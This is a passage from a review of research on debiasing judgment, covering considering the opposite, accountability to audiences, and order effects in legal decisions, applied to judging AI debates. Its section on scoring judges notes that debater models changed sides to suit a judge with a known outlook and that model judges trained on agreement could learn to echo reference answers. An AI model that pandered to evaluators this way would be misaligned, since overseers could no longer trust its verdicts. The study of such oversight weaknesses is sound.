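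Lenz and colleagues suggest that a single short instruction may be too weak for a complicated case, but their pilot study suggests another explanation. Readers who saw only the incriminating material rated the man's guilt at 51 on average and the guilt of some unknown person at 41, a difference the pilot was too small to confirm. If the material did not make people strongly suspect the man, there was little bias for any instruction to remove. Lenz and colleagues raise the same problem about some earlier studies that found no benefit. Maegherman (2023), in *Tunnel Vision in Decisions on Guilt*, describes the record of methods tried so far as mixed, which seems fair. Axt and To call considering the opposite a widely successful strategy, but the successes they list mostly involve estimates, ratings and levels of confidence.

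How the instruction works may explain why estimates move and verdicts don't. Axt and To list three possible processes. People may split the difference between two possibilities, become less certain and move to the middle of the scale, or imagine how each outcome could come about and judge the more easily imagined one to be more likely. The first two would make a judge less confident without changing the verdict, so only the third could change who wins. Suppose a judge is 70 percent sure of side A when A speaks first and 40 percent sure when A speaks second. If the instruction moves both figures halfway to 50, they become 60 and 45. The judge's confidence now varies less with the order, but the judge still chooses A in one order and B in the other, so the order gap in verdicts is as large as before.

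### The missing tests on order

Psychologists have tested the instruction on biased assimilation, questions about personality, overconfidence, anchoring and hindsight. Direct tests on order effects are very rare, and none of the experiments described above is one. Maegherman's thesis, *Facilitating falsification in legal decision-making*, covers both topics, but it treats changing the order of the evidence as a possible way to encourage falsification. It does not examine whether falsification would make verdicts depend less on order.

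It would be easy to test whether considering the opposite reduces order effects. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026) describes research in which physicians reached different diagnoses depending on whether they saw the laboratory results or the physical examination findings first. An experimenter could repeat this research, ask half the physicians to consider the opposite before making a diagnosis, and see whether the order affects their diagnoses less.

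Of the biases that researchers have studied, anchoring is the closest to primacy, because an early number influences what people think of later, and early information may have a similar effect in primacy. In Asch's experiment, people who heard "intelligent" first seemed to interpret "impulsive" to fit it. Asking them how they would have understood "impulsive" on its own might weaken the first impression. But a remedy for anchoring may not work for order effects, because people given different anchors have received different information, whereas people in an order experiment all receive the same information.

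With recency, the effect of the instruction may depend on when the judge receives it. Participants in the mock trial by Engel and colleagues leaned towards guilt halfway through if they had seen only incriminating evidence, but had swung towards innocence by the end. Telling them halfway through to consider that the defendant might be innocent would push them in the same direction as the remaining evidence, and could make the swing larger. Telling them at the end to consider that the defendant might be guilty would push them back towards guilt and might reduce the order effect, though no experiment has settled whether it would.

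### Language models

The evidence on language models is also indirect. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 100 questions. For 60 of them, the model first had to answer whether the correct figure was higher or lower than a given number (for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords), and then give its own estimate. For the other 40, the prompt gave an irrelevant number before the question, such as the number on which a slot machine had stopped. The researchers counted a question as anchored if the number's effect on the answers was both significant and substantial.

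By this measure, between 22 and 61 percent of questions were anchored, depending on the model. The two models that reason at length before answering, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, had the lowest shares, at 22 and 25 percent. Huang and colleagues then tried several remedies on two smaller models. The table shows the share of questions still anchored under the remedies that involve further thought.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
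|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Request to think carefully and cautiously | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Extra turn in which to refine the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Setting a standard for rethinking, then answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |

The request to think carefully, which resembles the instruction to be fair, did not help either model, and neither did an extra turn for revision. The two-step procedure in the last row helped Llama. It also reduced Qwen's anchoring on the higher-or-lower questions from 43 to 35 percent, but increased it on the questions with irrelevant numbers from 35 to 50 percent. With about 100 questions, a change of two or three percentage points is only two or three questions, so the small differences in the table may be noise.

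None of these remedies had the model give reasons against the number it had just seen, so the study does not show whether considering the opposite works on language models. Huang and colleagues suggest that balanced information in the text may dilute an anchor's influence, and reasons against the anchor would add such information. But those reasons might overcorrect, as the German students' may have done, since writing three objections adds three pieces of one-sided text to the model's context. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are also far weaker than the models of 2026, which would need separate tests.

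## Accountability to an audience whose views are known or unknown

An instruction to consider the opposite only helps if people follow it, and usually nobody can see whether they do. Accountability gives people their own reason to look for objections, but also a reason to work out what the person they answer to wants to hear. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran experiments in the 1980s to find out when people do each.

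### Three responses to having to justify oneself

Earlier findings on accountability seemed to conflict. In Tetlock's own experiments, people who expected to justify their views were less attached to first impressions and less overconfident. But negotiators who had to answer to the people they represented found it harder to compromise, probably because those people wanted them to be tough. Fox and Staw also found in 1979 that decision makers committed the most resources to a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board of directors.

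Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, argue that the effect of accountability depends on whether people know the audience's views and whether they have already committed themselves to a position. People who know the views and have made no commitment tend to conform, because adopting a position the audience accepts saves them from having to weigh the arguments. People who don't know the views cannot do this, so they try to anticipate the objections that critics on any side might raise, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism. People who have already taken a position spend most of their thought on justifying it (defensive bolstering), because they don't want to seem to lack the courage of their convictions.

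People can also mix these responses. Someone facing an unknown audience might guess its views and shift their own view towards that guess, while still thinking about objections.

### Four policy issues and an expected conversation

To test these predictions, the researchers asked 325 students about affirmative action quotas, tuition at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. They told one group that their answers were confidential and that researchers at another institution would analyse them. The others expected to explain and justify their opinions to another student in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about this partner's views, some heard that the partner was consistently liberal, and some that the partner was consistently conservative.

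Half of the students wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policies, and the other half rated the policies first. All the students who expected a conversation knew about it before they started writing or rating.

The ratings ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal views. Coders also scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which measures whether a person sees several sides of an issue and connects them. A student who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. One torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. A student who weighed the perspectives of victims and criminals and supported the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was certain scored 5.

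| Expected partner | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Liberalism, thoughts first | Liberalism, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

All three responses appeared. Among students who wrote their thoughts first, those with a partner whose views they did not know had the most complex thoughts. Those with a liberal partner gave ratings about 0.7 points more liberal than students who expected no conversation, and those with a conservative partner gave ratings about 0.4 points more conservative. Among students who rated the policies first, expecting a conversation made their thoughts simpler. Stating a position did not have this effect on its own, since students who expected no conversation scored about the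 same on complexity in either order. Bolstering seems to have required both stating a position and expecting to defend it to someone.

Students with an unknown partner did not move far toward the middle of the scale to avoid conflict. Their average rating was 4.68, close to the 4.80 of students with no partner, and the midpoint was 4. Their extra complexity therefore looks like real thought about objections, but not much of it, since their average complexity score of 2.05 was well short of 3, the score for clearly recognising two sides. More complex thoughts are also not necessarily better, and the four issues had no answer key to show whether these students judged them better.

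### Whether people change their minds or only their answers

Students who rated the policies straight away gave nearly the same ratings whether their partner was liberal or conservative, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected conformity to be quick and almost automatic. Only students who had first written down their thoughts shifted their ratings towards the partner's views. The researchers concluded that these students had imagined how the partner saw the issue and adopted some of that perspective. If so, giving people more time to think can make them conform more when they know what the audience believes.

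The written thoughts give some support to this explanation. The researchers had promised to keep them confidential, whereas the partner would see the ratings. Even so, students expecting a liberal partner listed an average of 2.00 liberal thoughts and 0.49 conservative ones per issue, compared with 1.49 and 0.93 for students expecting a conservative partner. Adjusting statistically for these thoughts reduced the partner's effect on the ratings but did not eliminate it. Some of the conformity may therefore have been in what students told the partner and not in what they thought. The rest could reflect a change of belief, or the students may have been rehearsing arguments for the conversation without accepting them.

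A better test would be to cancel the conversation and ask for the opinions again in confidence. Opinions that people had changed only to please the partner should then revert. Tetlock and colleagues did not try this, so their experiment cannot show how much of the shift would have lasted. This matters for choosing a remedy, because keeping a judge's vote secret from the audience would help against pretence, but not if the judge has already come to see the question as the audience does.

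### Fans who want their team to win

Markman and Hirt (2002), in *Social Prediction and the “Allegiance Bias”*, tested accountability on people with a strong preference for one outcome. They had first tried a version of considering the opposite. American football fans read about a coming game between Notre Dame and Miami, explained how one of the teams might win, and then rated the likely result on a scale from 1 (Miami) to 13 (Notre Dame). Students who supported neither team averaged 9.27 after explaining a Notre Dame win and 6.06 after explaining a Miami win. Notre Dame fans averaged 9.71 and 9.13, so the exercise hardly affected them. Of the 37 fans who had to explain a win by the rival team, ten added, unprompted, why their own team would win.

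In a second experiment, 44 fans of Indiana University's basketball team predicted the result of a game against Michigan. Three of the four groups expected to justify their predictions to a graduate student interested in sports writing. Depending on the group, the student was an Indiana fan, a Michigan fan, or someone who followed the league without naming a team.

| Expected partner | Likely winner (1 = Michigan, 13 = Indiana) | Predicted margin for Indiana | Complexity |
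|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | +4.45 points | 3.09 |
| Indiana fan | 8.57 | +4.00 points | 3.30 |
| Michigan fan | 7.73 | +4.09 points | 3.45 |
| Allegiance unknown | 5.05 | −2.82 points | 4.55 |

Only the fans who did not know their partner's views stopped predicting an Indiana win, and they also wrote the most complex descriptions of the game. Fans who expected to meet a Michigan supporter did not conform. Markman and Hirt had predicted this, reasoning that fans care too much about their team to give way and would prepare counterarguments instead. People with a strong loyalty may therefore not conform even when they know their audience's views.

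Markman and Hirt describe the fans with an unknown partner as less biased, but these fans went past neutral and predicted a Michigan win by almost three points. That could be a fair reading of the evidence or an overcorrection, depending on how good the teams were, and the experiment had no neutral readers for comparison. The size of the effect is also uncertain because each group had about eleven fans.

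### Advertising staff, regulators and judges

Most experiments on accountability use students, but *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 experiment, used staff from several advertising agencies. The staff privately judged 12 advertisements, saw research data about the advertisements, and then predicted how much consumers would like each one. *Do the Right Thing* reports that expecting to justify their predictions led account managers and researchers to give the research more weight, but led creative staff to give it less.

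The likely reason is that supervisors in the research and account departments favoured numbers, while those in the creative department favoured empathy and personal judgment. People may therefore know which kind of reasoning an audience respects without knowing which answer it prefers, a situation that the experiment with the four policy issues did not cover. Accountability also made the staff more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate.

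*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) reports experiments that adapted one of Tetlock's studies, about a murder case, to public regulation. 86 students, 77 regulators, and 85 judges and other legal professionals in the Netherlands read 18 pieces of evidence about the head of a bankrupt organisation, half suggesting mismanagement and half suggesting innocence. Among both the students and the regulators, people who read the incriminating half last thought mismanagement more likely. This recency effect was slightly stronger among the regulators.

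The results from the first two groups do not show what accountability does, because many participants missed or ignored the sentence telling them that someone would assess their judgment. For the third group, the researchers strengthened the announcement so that participants expected to explain themselves face to face to peers and professors. Those participants recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes, but they did not weigh the two sides against each other more often in their written reasons. The researchers also list the absence of recency as a benefit of accountability, but their results section gives no figures comparing the order effect with and without accountability. The finding that professionals who expect to explain themselves read more carefully is better supported.

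The same researchers cite a 2019 review by Aleksovska and others, which found that 83 percent of the experiments took place in a laboratory and 73 percent used students. Accountability had consistently larger effects on students than on professionals, so it probably affects trained judges less than the classic experiments suggest.

### Lerner and Tetlock's conditions

In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under fairly narrow conditions. The evidence for some of these conditions is much stronger than for others.

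- **People learn about it before forming an opinion.** The complexity scores above support this directly, since the same unknown partner raised complexity before students stated a position and lowered it afterwards. A related question is whether people must learn of it before they see the evidence.
- **They do not know the audience's views.** The students and the basketball fans both thought in more complex ways when their partner's views were unknown.
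- **The audience wants accuracy.** This is plausible, but mostly by inference. The advertising staff appear to have given their supervisors the kind of reasoning they liked, which is not always the kind that predicts best.
- **The audience is interested in how people reach a judgment more than in the result.** Many laboratory experiments support this, but a long forecasting experiment does not.
- **The audience is reasonably well informed.** Tetlock studied the tendency to assume that the writer of an essay believes what it argues, even when circumstances pushed the writer to argue it. Expecting to justify a judgment reduced this error. Expecting only to pass one's impression on to someone who knew nothing about the matter increased it. The comparison changes two things at once, since the second group did not have to justify anything.
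- **The audience has a legitimate reason to ask.** Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, cite research showing that people react badly to systems that treat them as lazy or incompetent. They also point out that a request to help the experimenter understand one's view sends a different signal from a demand to defend it. How much such wording changes judgment remains largely untested.

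Even under these conditions, accountability does not reduce every bias. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that it reduces biases that come from too little self-criticism or from overlooking relevant evidence. A person who already uses all the evidence but lacks the knowledge to interpret it will gain little from trying harder. In a later chapter, *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, Lerner and Tetlock (2003) set out to predict when accountability would reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

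### Answering for the method or for the result

People can be required to justify how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or to answer for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Maegherman and colleagues drew a similar contrast in their murder case, where explaining the reasoning brought out more of the exonerating evidence but justifying the decision did not.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared process and outcome accountability in 1996 by having people estimate the attitudes of others. Process accountability produced better-calibrated probabilities, so things people called 70 percent likely were true closer to 70 percent of the time. The researchers argued that outcome accountability gives people a reason to do well but doesn't show them how. It may also make them anxious, whereas people accountable for their method know that a sensible procedure will be a good enough defence.

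Patil and colleagues noticed a problem with this comparison in much of the literature. In most experiments, people under process accountability did not know what their evaluators considered a good method, while people under outcome accountability often knew the standard, such as a statistical model, the opinion of supposed experts or their teammates' judgment. The advantage of process accountability may therefore come partly from facing an audience with unknown views. If an organisation tells its staff exactly which procedures it approves of, they can conform to them as easily as the students conformed to a liberal partner. The experiments also tended to offer an interview to people who answered for their method, but only a bonus to many who answered for the result, so the first group may have felt more respected.

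Other experiments suggest that the benefit depends on the task. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment*, found that process accountability led to better judgments when people could consider each piece of information separately, but not when the meaning of one piece depended on the others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports no benefit.

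*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) presents the largest challenge to the preference for process accountability. Over ten months, 1,850 people gave probabilities for geopolitical events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could answer up to 137 questions and update their forecasts until each question was settled. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, for their process, or equally for both.

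Half of the process score measured activity that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and including links in written explanations. For the other half, trained forecasters rated how useful the explanations were and how well they applied the guidelines everyone had learned. The Brier score measured accuracy by adding up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. For example, a forecast that gives 75 percent to the correct one of two outcomes scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125.

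When Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each condition, the averages scored 0.277 under outcome accountability, 0.297 under the mixture and 0.330 under process accountability (lower is better). Someone who always gave the correct one of two outcomes a probability of 63, 61 or 59 percent would get roughly these scores. Among individual forecasters, the gap between outcome and process accountability was smaller, at 0.018, and disappeared on another measure of accuracy. The gap was larger on questions that appeared later in the season, which suggests that people held accountable for accuracy learned more from experience.

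This learning may have come from feedback as much as from accountability. Forecasters accountable for accuracy saw their Brier scores about three times a month. Those accountable for their process learned how events turned out but did not see their scores until the season had ended. A separate group with no accountability did much worse than a comparable outcome-accountable group, scoring 0.411 against 0.282, but it also received no training or feedback. Training probably explains little of that difference, because outcome-accountable forecasters did about as well without training as with it.

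Process accountability made people better at explaining themselves. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6 percent of their encounters with explanations from the process group, compared with 8.2 percent for the outcome group. Readers who changed their forecasts improved their accuracy by about the same amount whichever group's explanation they had read. People who had to explain their reasoning became more persuasive without forecasting better, so a well-written justification is weak evidence that the judgment behind it is sound.

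### Scoring judges by agreement

The people who run AI debates need a way to check and reward their judges. On a factual question, they can compare the verdict with a known answer, as in the forecasting tournament, where every question was eventually settled and mistakes visibly worsened a forecaster's score. The results of Chang and colleagues are a reason to score judges on such questions and show them their scores promptly.

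On a question of value, the organisers can only compare the verdict with somebody's opinion, such as that of the AI laboratory, a panel of ethicists or the majority of other judges. This resembles outcome accountability, except that the outcome is the audience's opinion. Even if nobody tells the judges the audience's views, they learn something about those views from each score, and after enough scores they are answering to an audience whose views they know.

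Suppose a laboratory pays judges for agreeing with its answers to debates about liberty and public safety, and its answers favour liberty in nine cases out of ten. A judge who ignores the debates and always chooses liberty would agree with the laboratory 90 percent of the time. A judge who weighs the arguments carefully and disagrees with the laboratory in a quarter of the cases would agree only 75 percent of the time and earn less. The first judge would also have an order gap of zero, because the order of the arguments would never change the answer. The laboratory could easily think that its scoring had corrected an order effect when it had taught the judge to ignore the arguments.

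If a panel of experts replaces the laboratory, judges learn the panel's views instead, and they may adopt those views more readily because the panel is expert. If the panel's members disagree unpredictably, their scores reveal less about their views but also give noisier feedback to judges trying to improve. Scoring by majority rewards judges for predicting one another, so a view could win because each judge wrongly believes it is popular. Debaters also have a reason to learn the audience's views, and the models Carro and colleagues tested readily changed sides to suit a judge whose outlook they knew.

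Scoring judges on their reasoning instead of their verdicts avoids some of this, but only while they cannot predict what the reviewers like. If reviewers consistently reward long explanations or a particular moral vocabulary, judges can supply them, much as the advertising staff adapted to their departments. The same concern applies to model judges, perhaps more strongly, because training on agreement would adjust the model directly towards the reference answers. All the accountability experiments described here used people, so how far their results apply to models is unknown.

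An experiment could measure how strongly agreement scores affect human judges. Two groups would read the same debates about values, with one group scored on agreement with a panel that leans towards liberty and the other on agreement with a panel that leans towards safety. If the groups' verdicts moved apart over time, the judges would be learning their panels' opinions from the scores. A final round of secret, unscored verdicts would then show whether the judges had changed their minds or had only been giving answers that scored well.

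## The murder-case experiment on when accountability must be announced

Lerner and Tetlock's first condition was that people should learn they are accountable before they form an opinion. Someone reading about a murder starts forming an opinion with the first piece of evidence, so learning about accountability after the last piece may be too late. Tetlock tested this in *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983).

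### Before the evidence or after it

Tetlock gave people incriminating and exonerating evidence from a murder case, varied the order in which they read it, and asked them how likely the defendant was to be guilty. One group did not have to justify their judgments to anyone. A second group, with pre-exposure accountability, learned before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments. A third group, with post-exposure accountability, learned this after reading the evidence but before giving a judgment.

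The people who did not have to justify anything and those who learned of their accountability after reading both showed a primacy effect. They thought the defendant more likely to be guilty when the incriminating evidence came first. Those who knew before reading that they would be accountable showed no primacy effect and remembered the evidence better. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, attribute results like these to more complex thinking, which makes people less likely to interpret later evidence in light of a first impression.

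The third group is there to rule out the possibility that people who expect to defend a judgment may just avoid extreme answers because moderate ones are easier to justify. Suppose people privately feel 80 percent sure of guilt when the incriminating evidence comes first and 40 percent sure when it comes last. If they all report a figure halfway between their real belief and 50, they will say 65 and 45. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 20, even though nobody has reasoned better about the case.

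People who learned they were accountable only after reading the evidence had the same reason to be cautious, since they had not yet given their answers. But the order of the evidence still affected their judgments, so caution alone probably does not explain why the effect disappeared among people who knew beforehand. The difference in memory supports this, because answering cautiously does not help people remember witnesses.

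The comparison does not completely rule out caution. The late announcement may have led people to defend the impression they had already formed, which could have hidden some caution in their answers. A late announcement might also work better for people who can reread the evidence with their audience in mind, as the judge of a written debate can.

### The same contrast with an answer key

The murder case had no known correct probability of guilt, so Tetlock's experiment shows that early accountability made people more consistent, but not that it made them more accurate. *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) repeated the comparison with a task that had right answers. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items on a personality questionnaire and had to predict the same people's answers to 16 others.

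The three groups were the same as before. Participants who knew they were accountable before they saw the first 16 answers described the test-takers in more complex terms and predicted their other answers more accurately than the other two groups did. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better. Since most people are overconfident, cautious reporting could have improved the confidence ratings, but it would not have helped participants predict the test-takers' answers.

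Early notice does not improve every kind of judgment. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) taught people to make estimates from several cues and asked them to justify their judgments on randomly selected trials. Having to justify their judgments changed neither their accuracy nor how they made them, in one experiment that required adding the cues and another that required multiplying them. These people had practised the task, so they may have had no misleading first impression for accountability to prevent. Judging a debate seems closer to Tetlock and Kim's task, because each debate presents new material and an early impression can affect how the judge interprets the rest.

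### Telling people to wait

A more direct remedy for primacy is to ask people to suspend judgment. Abraham Luchins tried this in 1957 with two paragraphs about a boy called Jim. In one, Jim acts friendly and outgoing, and in the other he keeps to himself. People who read both usually formed an impression that fitted whichever paragraph came first. Luchins weakened this effect by warning people about first impressions or by giving them another task between the paragraphs. Sometimes these measures gave the second paragraph more influence than the first.

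Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund (1983) found that primacy was stronger when people had little time and weaker when they expected someone to evaluate their judgment. They proposed that people stop looking for alternatives once they have an acceptable answer, and that time pressure makes them stop sooner while fear of being wrong keeps them looking. Asking a judge to justify a verdict may therefore achieve less if the judge also has to decide quickly.

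Courts already tell jurors not to decide too early, and Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo tested whether jurors comply in experiments described in Newswise's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001). They presented mock trials to 248 students and 148 people from a Wisconsin jury pool. Participants first watched a video, made for real jurors, that told them not to reach hasty conclusions. After each piece of evidence, they marked which side it favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards, and how confident they were that this verdict would win.

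About 75 percent of the students and 85 percent of the prospective jurors interpreted new evidence too favourably for the side they thought was ahead. Carlson and Russo call this predecisional distortion, because it happens before people decide. The percentages are less dramatic than they sound, since random variation alone would probably make about half of the participants appear to favour that side. But the prospective jurors distorted the evidence about twice as much as the students, and people distorted it more when they were more confident.

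*Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) describes a related experiment on consumer choice, in which researchers arranged the facts about two brands so that one took an early lead. About 70 percent of participants chose that brand. Distortion can therefore turn a small early advantage into a primacy effect. Bond and colleagues found that people also distort information when they evaluate a single product on its own.

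The video evidently did not stop jurors from leaning towards a verdict. It may have helped somewhat, but every juror watched it, so there was no comparison group. Carlson and Russo suggested a stricter instruction to avoid even a slight leaning until jurors have heard all the evidence. They cited unpublished evidence that people can greatly reduce the distortion once they know about it. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* describes a 1968 review of jury research in which Lawson also reported that warnings had some success against primacy.

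People may think they are following such an instruction when they are not. Klein and O'Brien found in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2018) that people expect to withhold judgment for longer than they do. A judge who sincerely promises to wait for the closing speeches may still decide during the opening ones.

### The belief-adjustment rule

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) proposed a rule that explains why the same person might show primacy in one situation and recency in another. In their model, people who judge after each item adjust their previous belief:

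*new belief = old belief + weight × strength of the new evidence*

Belief runs from 0 (certainly innocent) to 1 (certainly guilty), and the strength of the evidence runs from −1 to +1. New evidence of innocence is weighted by the old belief, so it has more effect on someone who was fairly sure of guilt. New evidence of guilt is weighted by one minus the old belief, so it has more effect on someone who was fairly sure of innocence. The full model also lets people differ in how sensitive they are to each kind of evidence, but the example below leaves this out.

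Suppose a juror's belief in guilt starts at 0.5, and the juror hears an incriminating item of strength +0.6 followed by an exonerating item of strength −0.6. The first raises the belief to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The second lowers it to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. In the opposite order, the belief falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. The same two items leave the juror leaning towards innocence in the first order and guilt in the second.

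A juror who followed the rules of probability would end at 50 percent in either order. Evidence that raises a belief in guilt from 50 to 80 percent multiplies the odds of guilt by four, and equally strong evidence of innocence divides them by four. People who use Hogarth and Einhorn's rule overshoot because the second item moves their belief more once the first has pushed it away from 50 percent.

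People can also wait, combine all the evidence, and adjust their starting belief once. If they give both items equal attention, +0.6 and −0.6 cancel out and the belief stays at 0.5. But if their attention fades and the second item counts only half as much, the belief shifts toward the first item.

| How the juror judges | Belief in guilt, incriminating item first | Belief in guilt, exonerating item first | Order effect |
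|---|---|---|---|
| After each item | 32% | 68% | Recency |
| Once at the end, equal attention | 50% | 50% | None |
| Once at the end, second item counts half | 65% | 35% | Primacy |

Hogarth and Einhorn expected people who judged once at the end to show primacy only when the task was short and simple. With complicated material such as a legal case, they thought people would find it too hard to keep everything in mind and would update their belief after each item even if nobody asked them to. That would produce recency whether people were asked to judge after each item or only at the end.

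### Law students who did the opposite of what researchers expected

In *Law and order effects*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2022) gave 407 law students a case about the shooting of a taxi driver. The students rated the suspect's guilt after reading a neutral description, after two pieces of evidence, and again after two more. The researchers expected a primacy effect, in which students who saw the incriminating evidence first would commit themselves to the suspect's guilt and resist changing their minds.

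| Order of evidence | Guilt rating at the start | After two items | After four items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating, then exonerating | 46 | 71 | 42 |
| Exonerating, then incriminating | 48 | 27 | 53 |

The students changed their minds easily, and the later evidence influenced them more. Their average ratings rose and fell as the belief-adjustment rule describes, though less sharply than in the numerical example. If the first change in each row reflects how strong the students thought that kind of evidence was, both groups should have ended at about 50 after seeing both kinds.

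Maegherman and colleagues also tested whether alternating the two kinds of evidence helps. Students whose sequence ended with an incriminating item gave an average rating of 55, and those whose sequence ended with an exonerating item gave 43. This gap is about as large as the one between the two groups in the table. Dividing each side's case into shorter turns may therefore not remove a recency effect, because one side still speaks last.

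The order did not significantly affect how many students would convict, so the recency effect may have been too small to change many verdicts. The students did not rate the last items as more important than the earlier ones, so they seem not to have noticed the effect, and asking judges what influenced them would probably not reveal it.

### Asking for a judgment along the way

Every student in that experiment gave interim ratings, so it cannot show whether the ratings contributed to the recency effect. *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) varied how often people gave ratings, using a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British woman wrongly convicted of murdering her two sons. The 159 participants read four items for the prosecution and four for the defence. Half gave a judgment after every item, and the other half after each set of four.

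Among people who judged after every item, the average estimate of guilt was 67 percent when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48 percent when the defence's did. The order also affected their verdicts. Order had no significant effect on the estimates or verdicts of people who judged after each set, although Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicted recency for them too. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that reading a whole set at once lets people fit the evidence into a single story, so the order matters less.

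In a second study, 93 people judged the first set item by item and the second set all at once. The average estimate was 61 percent when the prosecution's evidence came last and 55 percent when the defence's did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results suggest that recency depends on people judging the final evidence one item at a time, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate order effect.

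Qiao and Lagnado also asked the people who judged item by item how likely each item of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if she were innocent. Given these answers, they changed their beliefs roughly as probability theory required. Probability theory produces no order effect when the strength of each item stays the same, so the order had probably changed how strong people thought the evidence was.

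Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, tested the effect of a single interim rating on 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training, all in Poland. Each participant read summaries of six real criminal cases in two parts, one incriminating and one exonerating. They rated the suspect's guilt only after reading both parts in three cases, and also after the first part in the other three.

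The second part had more influence on the final ratings, and giving an interim rating increased this recency effect. Judges who rated the suspect's guilt after reading the incriminating part tended to end up more convinced of innocence than judges who only read it. The order changed the average final rating by 14 points on a 0-to-100 scale among the judges and by 21 points among people without legal training. The four groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no good evidence that legal training protects people from the order effect.

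Participants filled in their booklets at home, so nobody could check that they read the two parts in order or left their first ratings unchanged. Wojciechowski and colleagues repeated the study with psychology students under supervision and found both effects again. When the students returned three weeks later to judge slightly altered versions of the cases, the order still mattered but the interim rating no longer had a clear effect, possibly because many of them recognised the cases.

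Engel and colleagues found no such effect when they asked about half of their mock jurors, midway through the evidence, which way they leaned. In both studies, the order effect was about the same whether or not jurors had stated a leaning. However, the estimate is very imprecise. In the larger study, the question could have nearly doubled the order effect on verdicts or removed it.

| Experiment | Interim judgment | Effect on recency |
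|---|---|---|
| Qiao and Lagnado | After every item, compared with after each set of four | Larger when people judged every item |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | One guilt rating halfway, compared with none | Larger with the rating |
| Engel and colleagues | One yes-or-no leaning halfway, compared with none | No clear change |

Interim judgments can also make people cling to their first view. Wojciechowski and colleagues describe an experiment by Yearsley and Pothos in which people who gave more interim judgments of guilt or innocence were less likely to move away from their initial belief. This resembles the distortion Carlson and Russo found. One possible explanation is that people who have committed themselves to a view can reinterpret weak or ambiguous evidence to fit it, but overreact to strong evidence they cannot explain away. None of these experiments tested this by varying the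 strength of the later evidence.

### Remedies for recency

Telling people to wait and pay attention to later evidence could reduce a bias toward what comes first, but it could worsen a bias toward what comes last. Suppose an instruction lowers each side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points when it speaks first and raises it by 10 when it speaks second. The order gap would fall by 20 points, so a gap of +20 would disappear but a gap of −20 would become −40. This is a real risk, since Luchins's interruptions sometimes produced recency in people who would otherwise have shown primacy.

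Accountability might reduce both primacy and recency effects, because people who take in all the evidence more carefully should depend less on what comes first or last. The best evidence for this comes from auditing. Auditors read good and bad news about a company and judge whether it will survive, and the news they read last can influence them too much, which is a recency effect. Jane Kennedy (1993) found that accountability reduced recency among business students. The professional auditors she tested showed little recency to begin with, so accountability had little to correct. Barry Cushing and Sunita Ahlawat (1996) did find recency among auditors, but it disappeared when the auditors had to document the evidence in writing before giving a judgment.

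Writing down the evidence may help because it makes people go back to the early items. If so, it would work better against recency than against primacy, because someone with a strong first impression can misread later evidence and record the misreading.

### When to tell a debate judge, and when to ask

The organisers of a debate can tell judges before the opening statements that they will have to explain their verdict to someone whose views they do not know. This takes almost no effort, and both of Tetlock's experiments on timing suggest that it works better than telling them at the end. Timing may matter less for judges who have already had to explain a verdict, because they will probably expect to explain the next one.

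If questioning every judge is too expensive, the organisers could announce beforehand that they will question one in ten, chosen at random. All the judges would then have a reason to read carefully. But a small chance of having to explain oneself may be less effective than certainty, and the random checks used by Hoffmann and colleagues did not make people more accurate.

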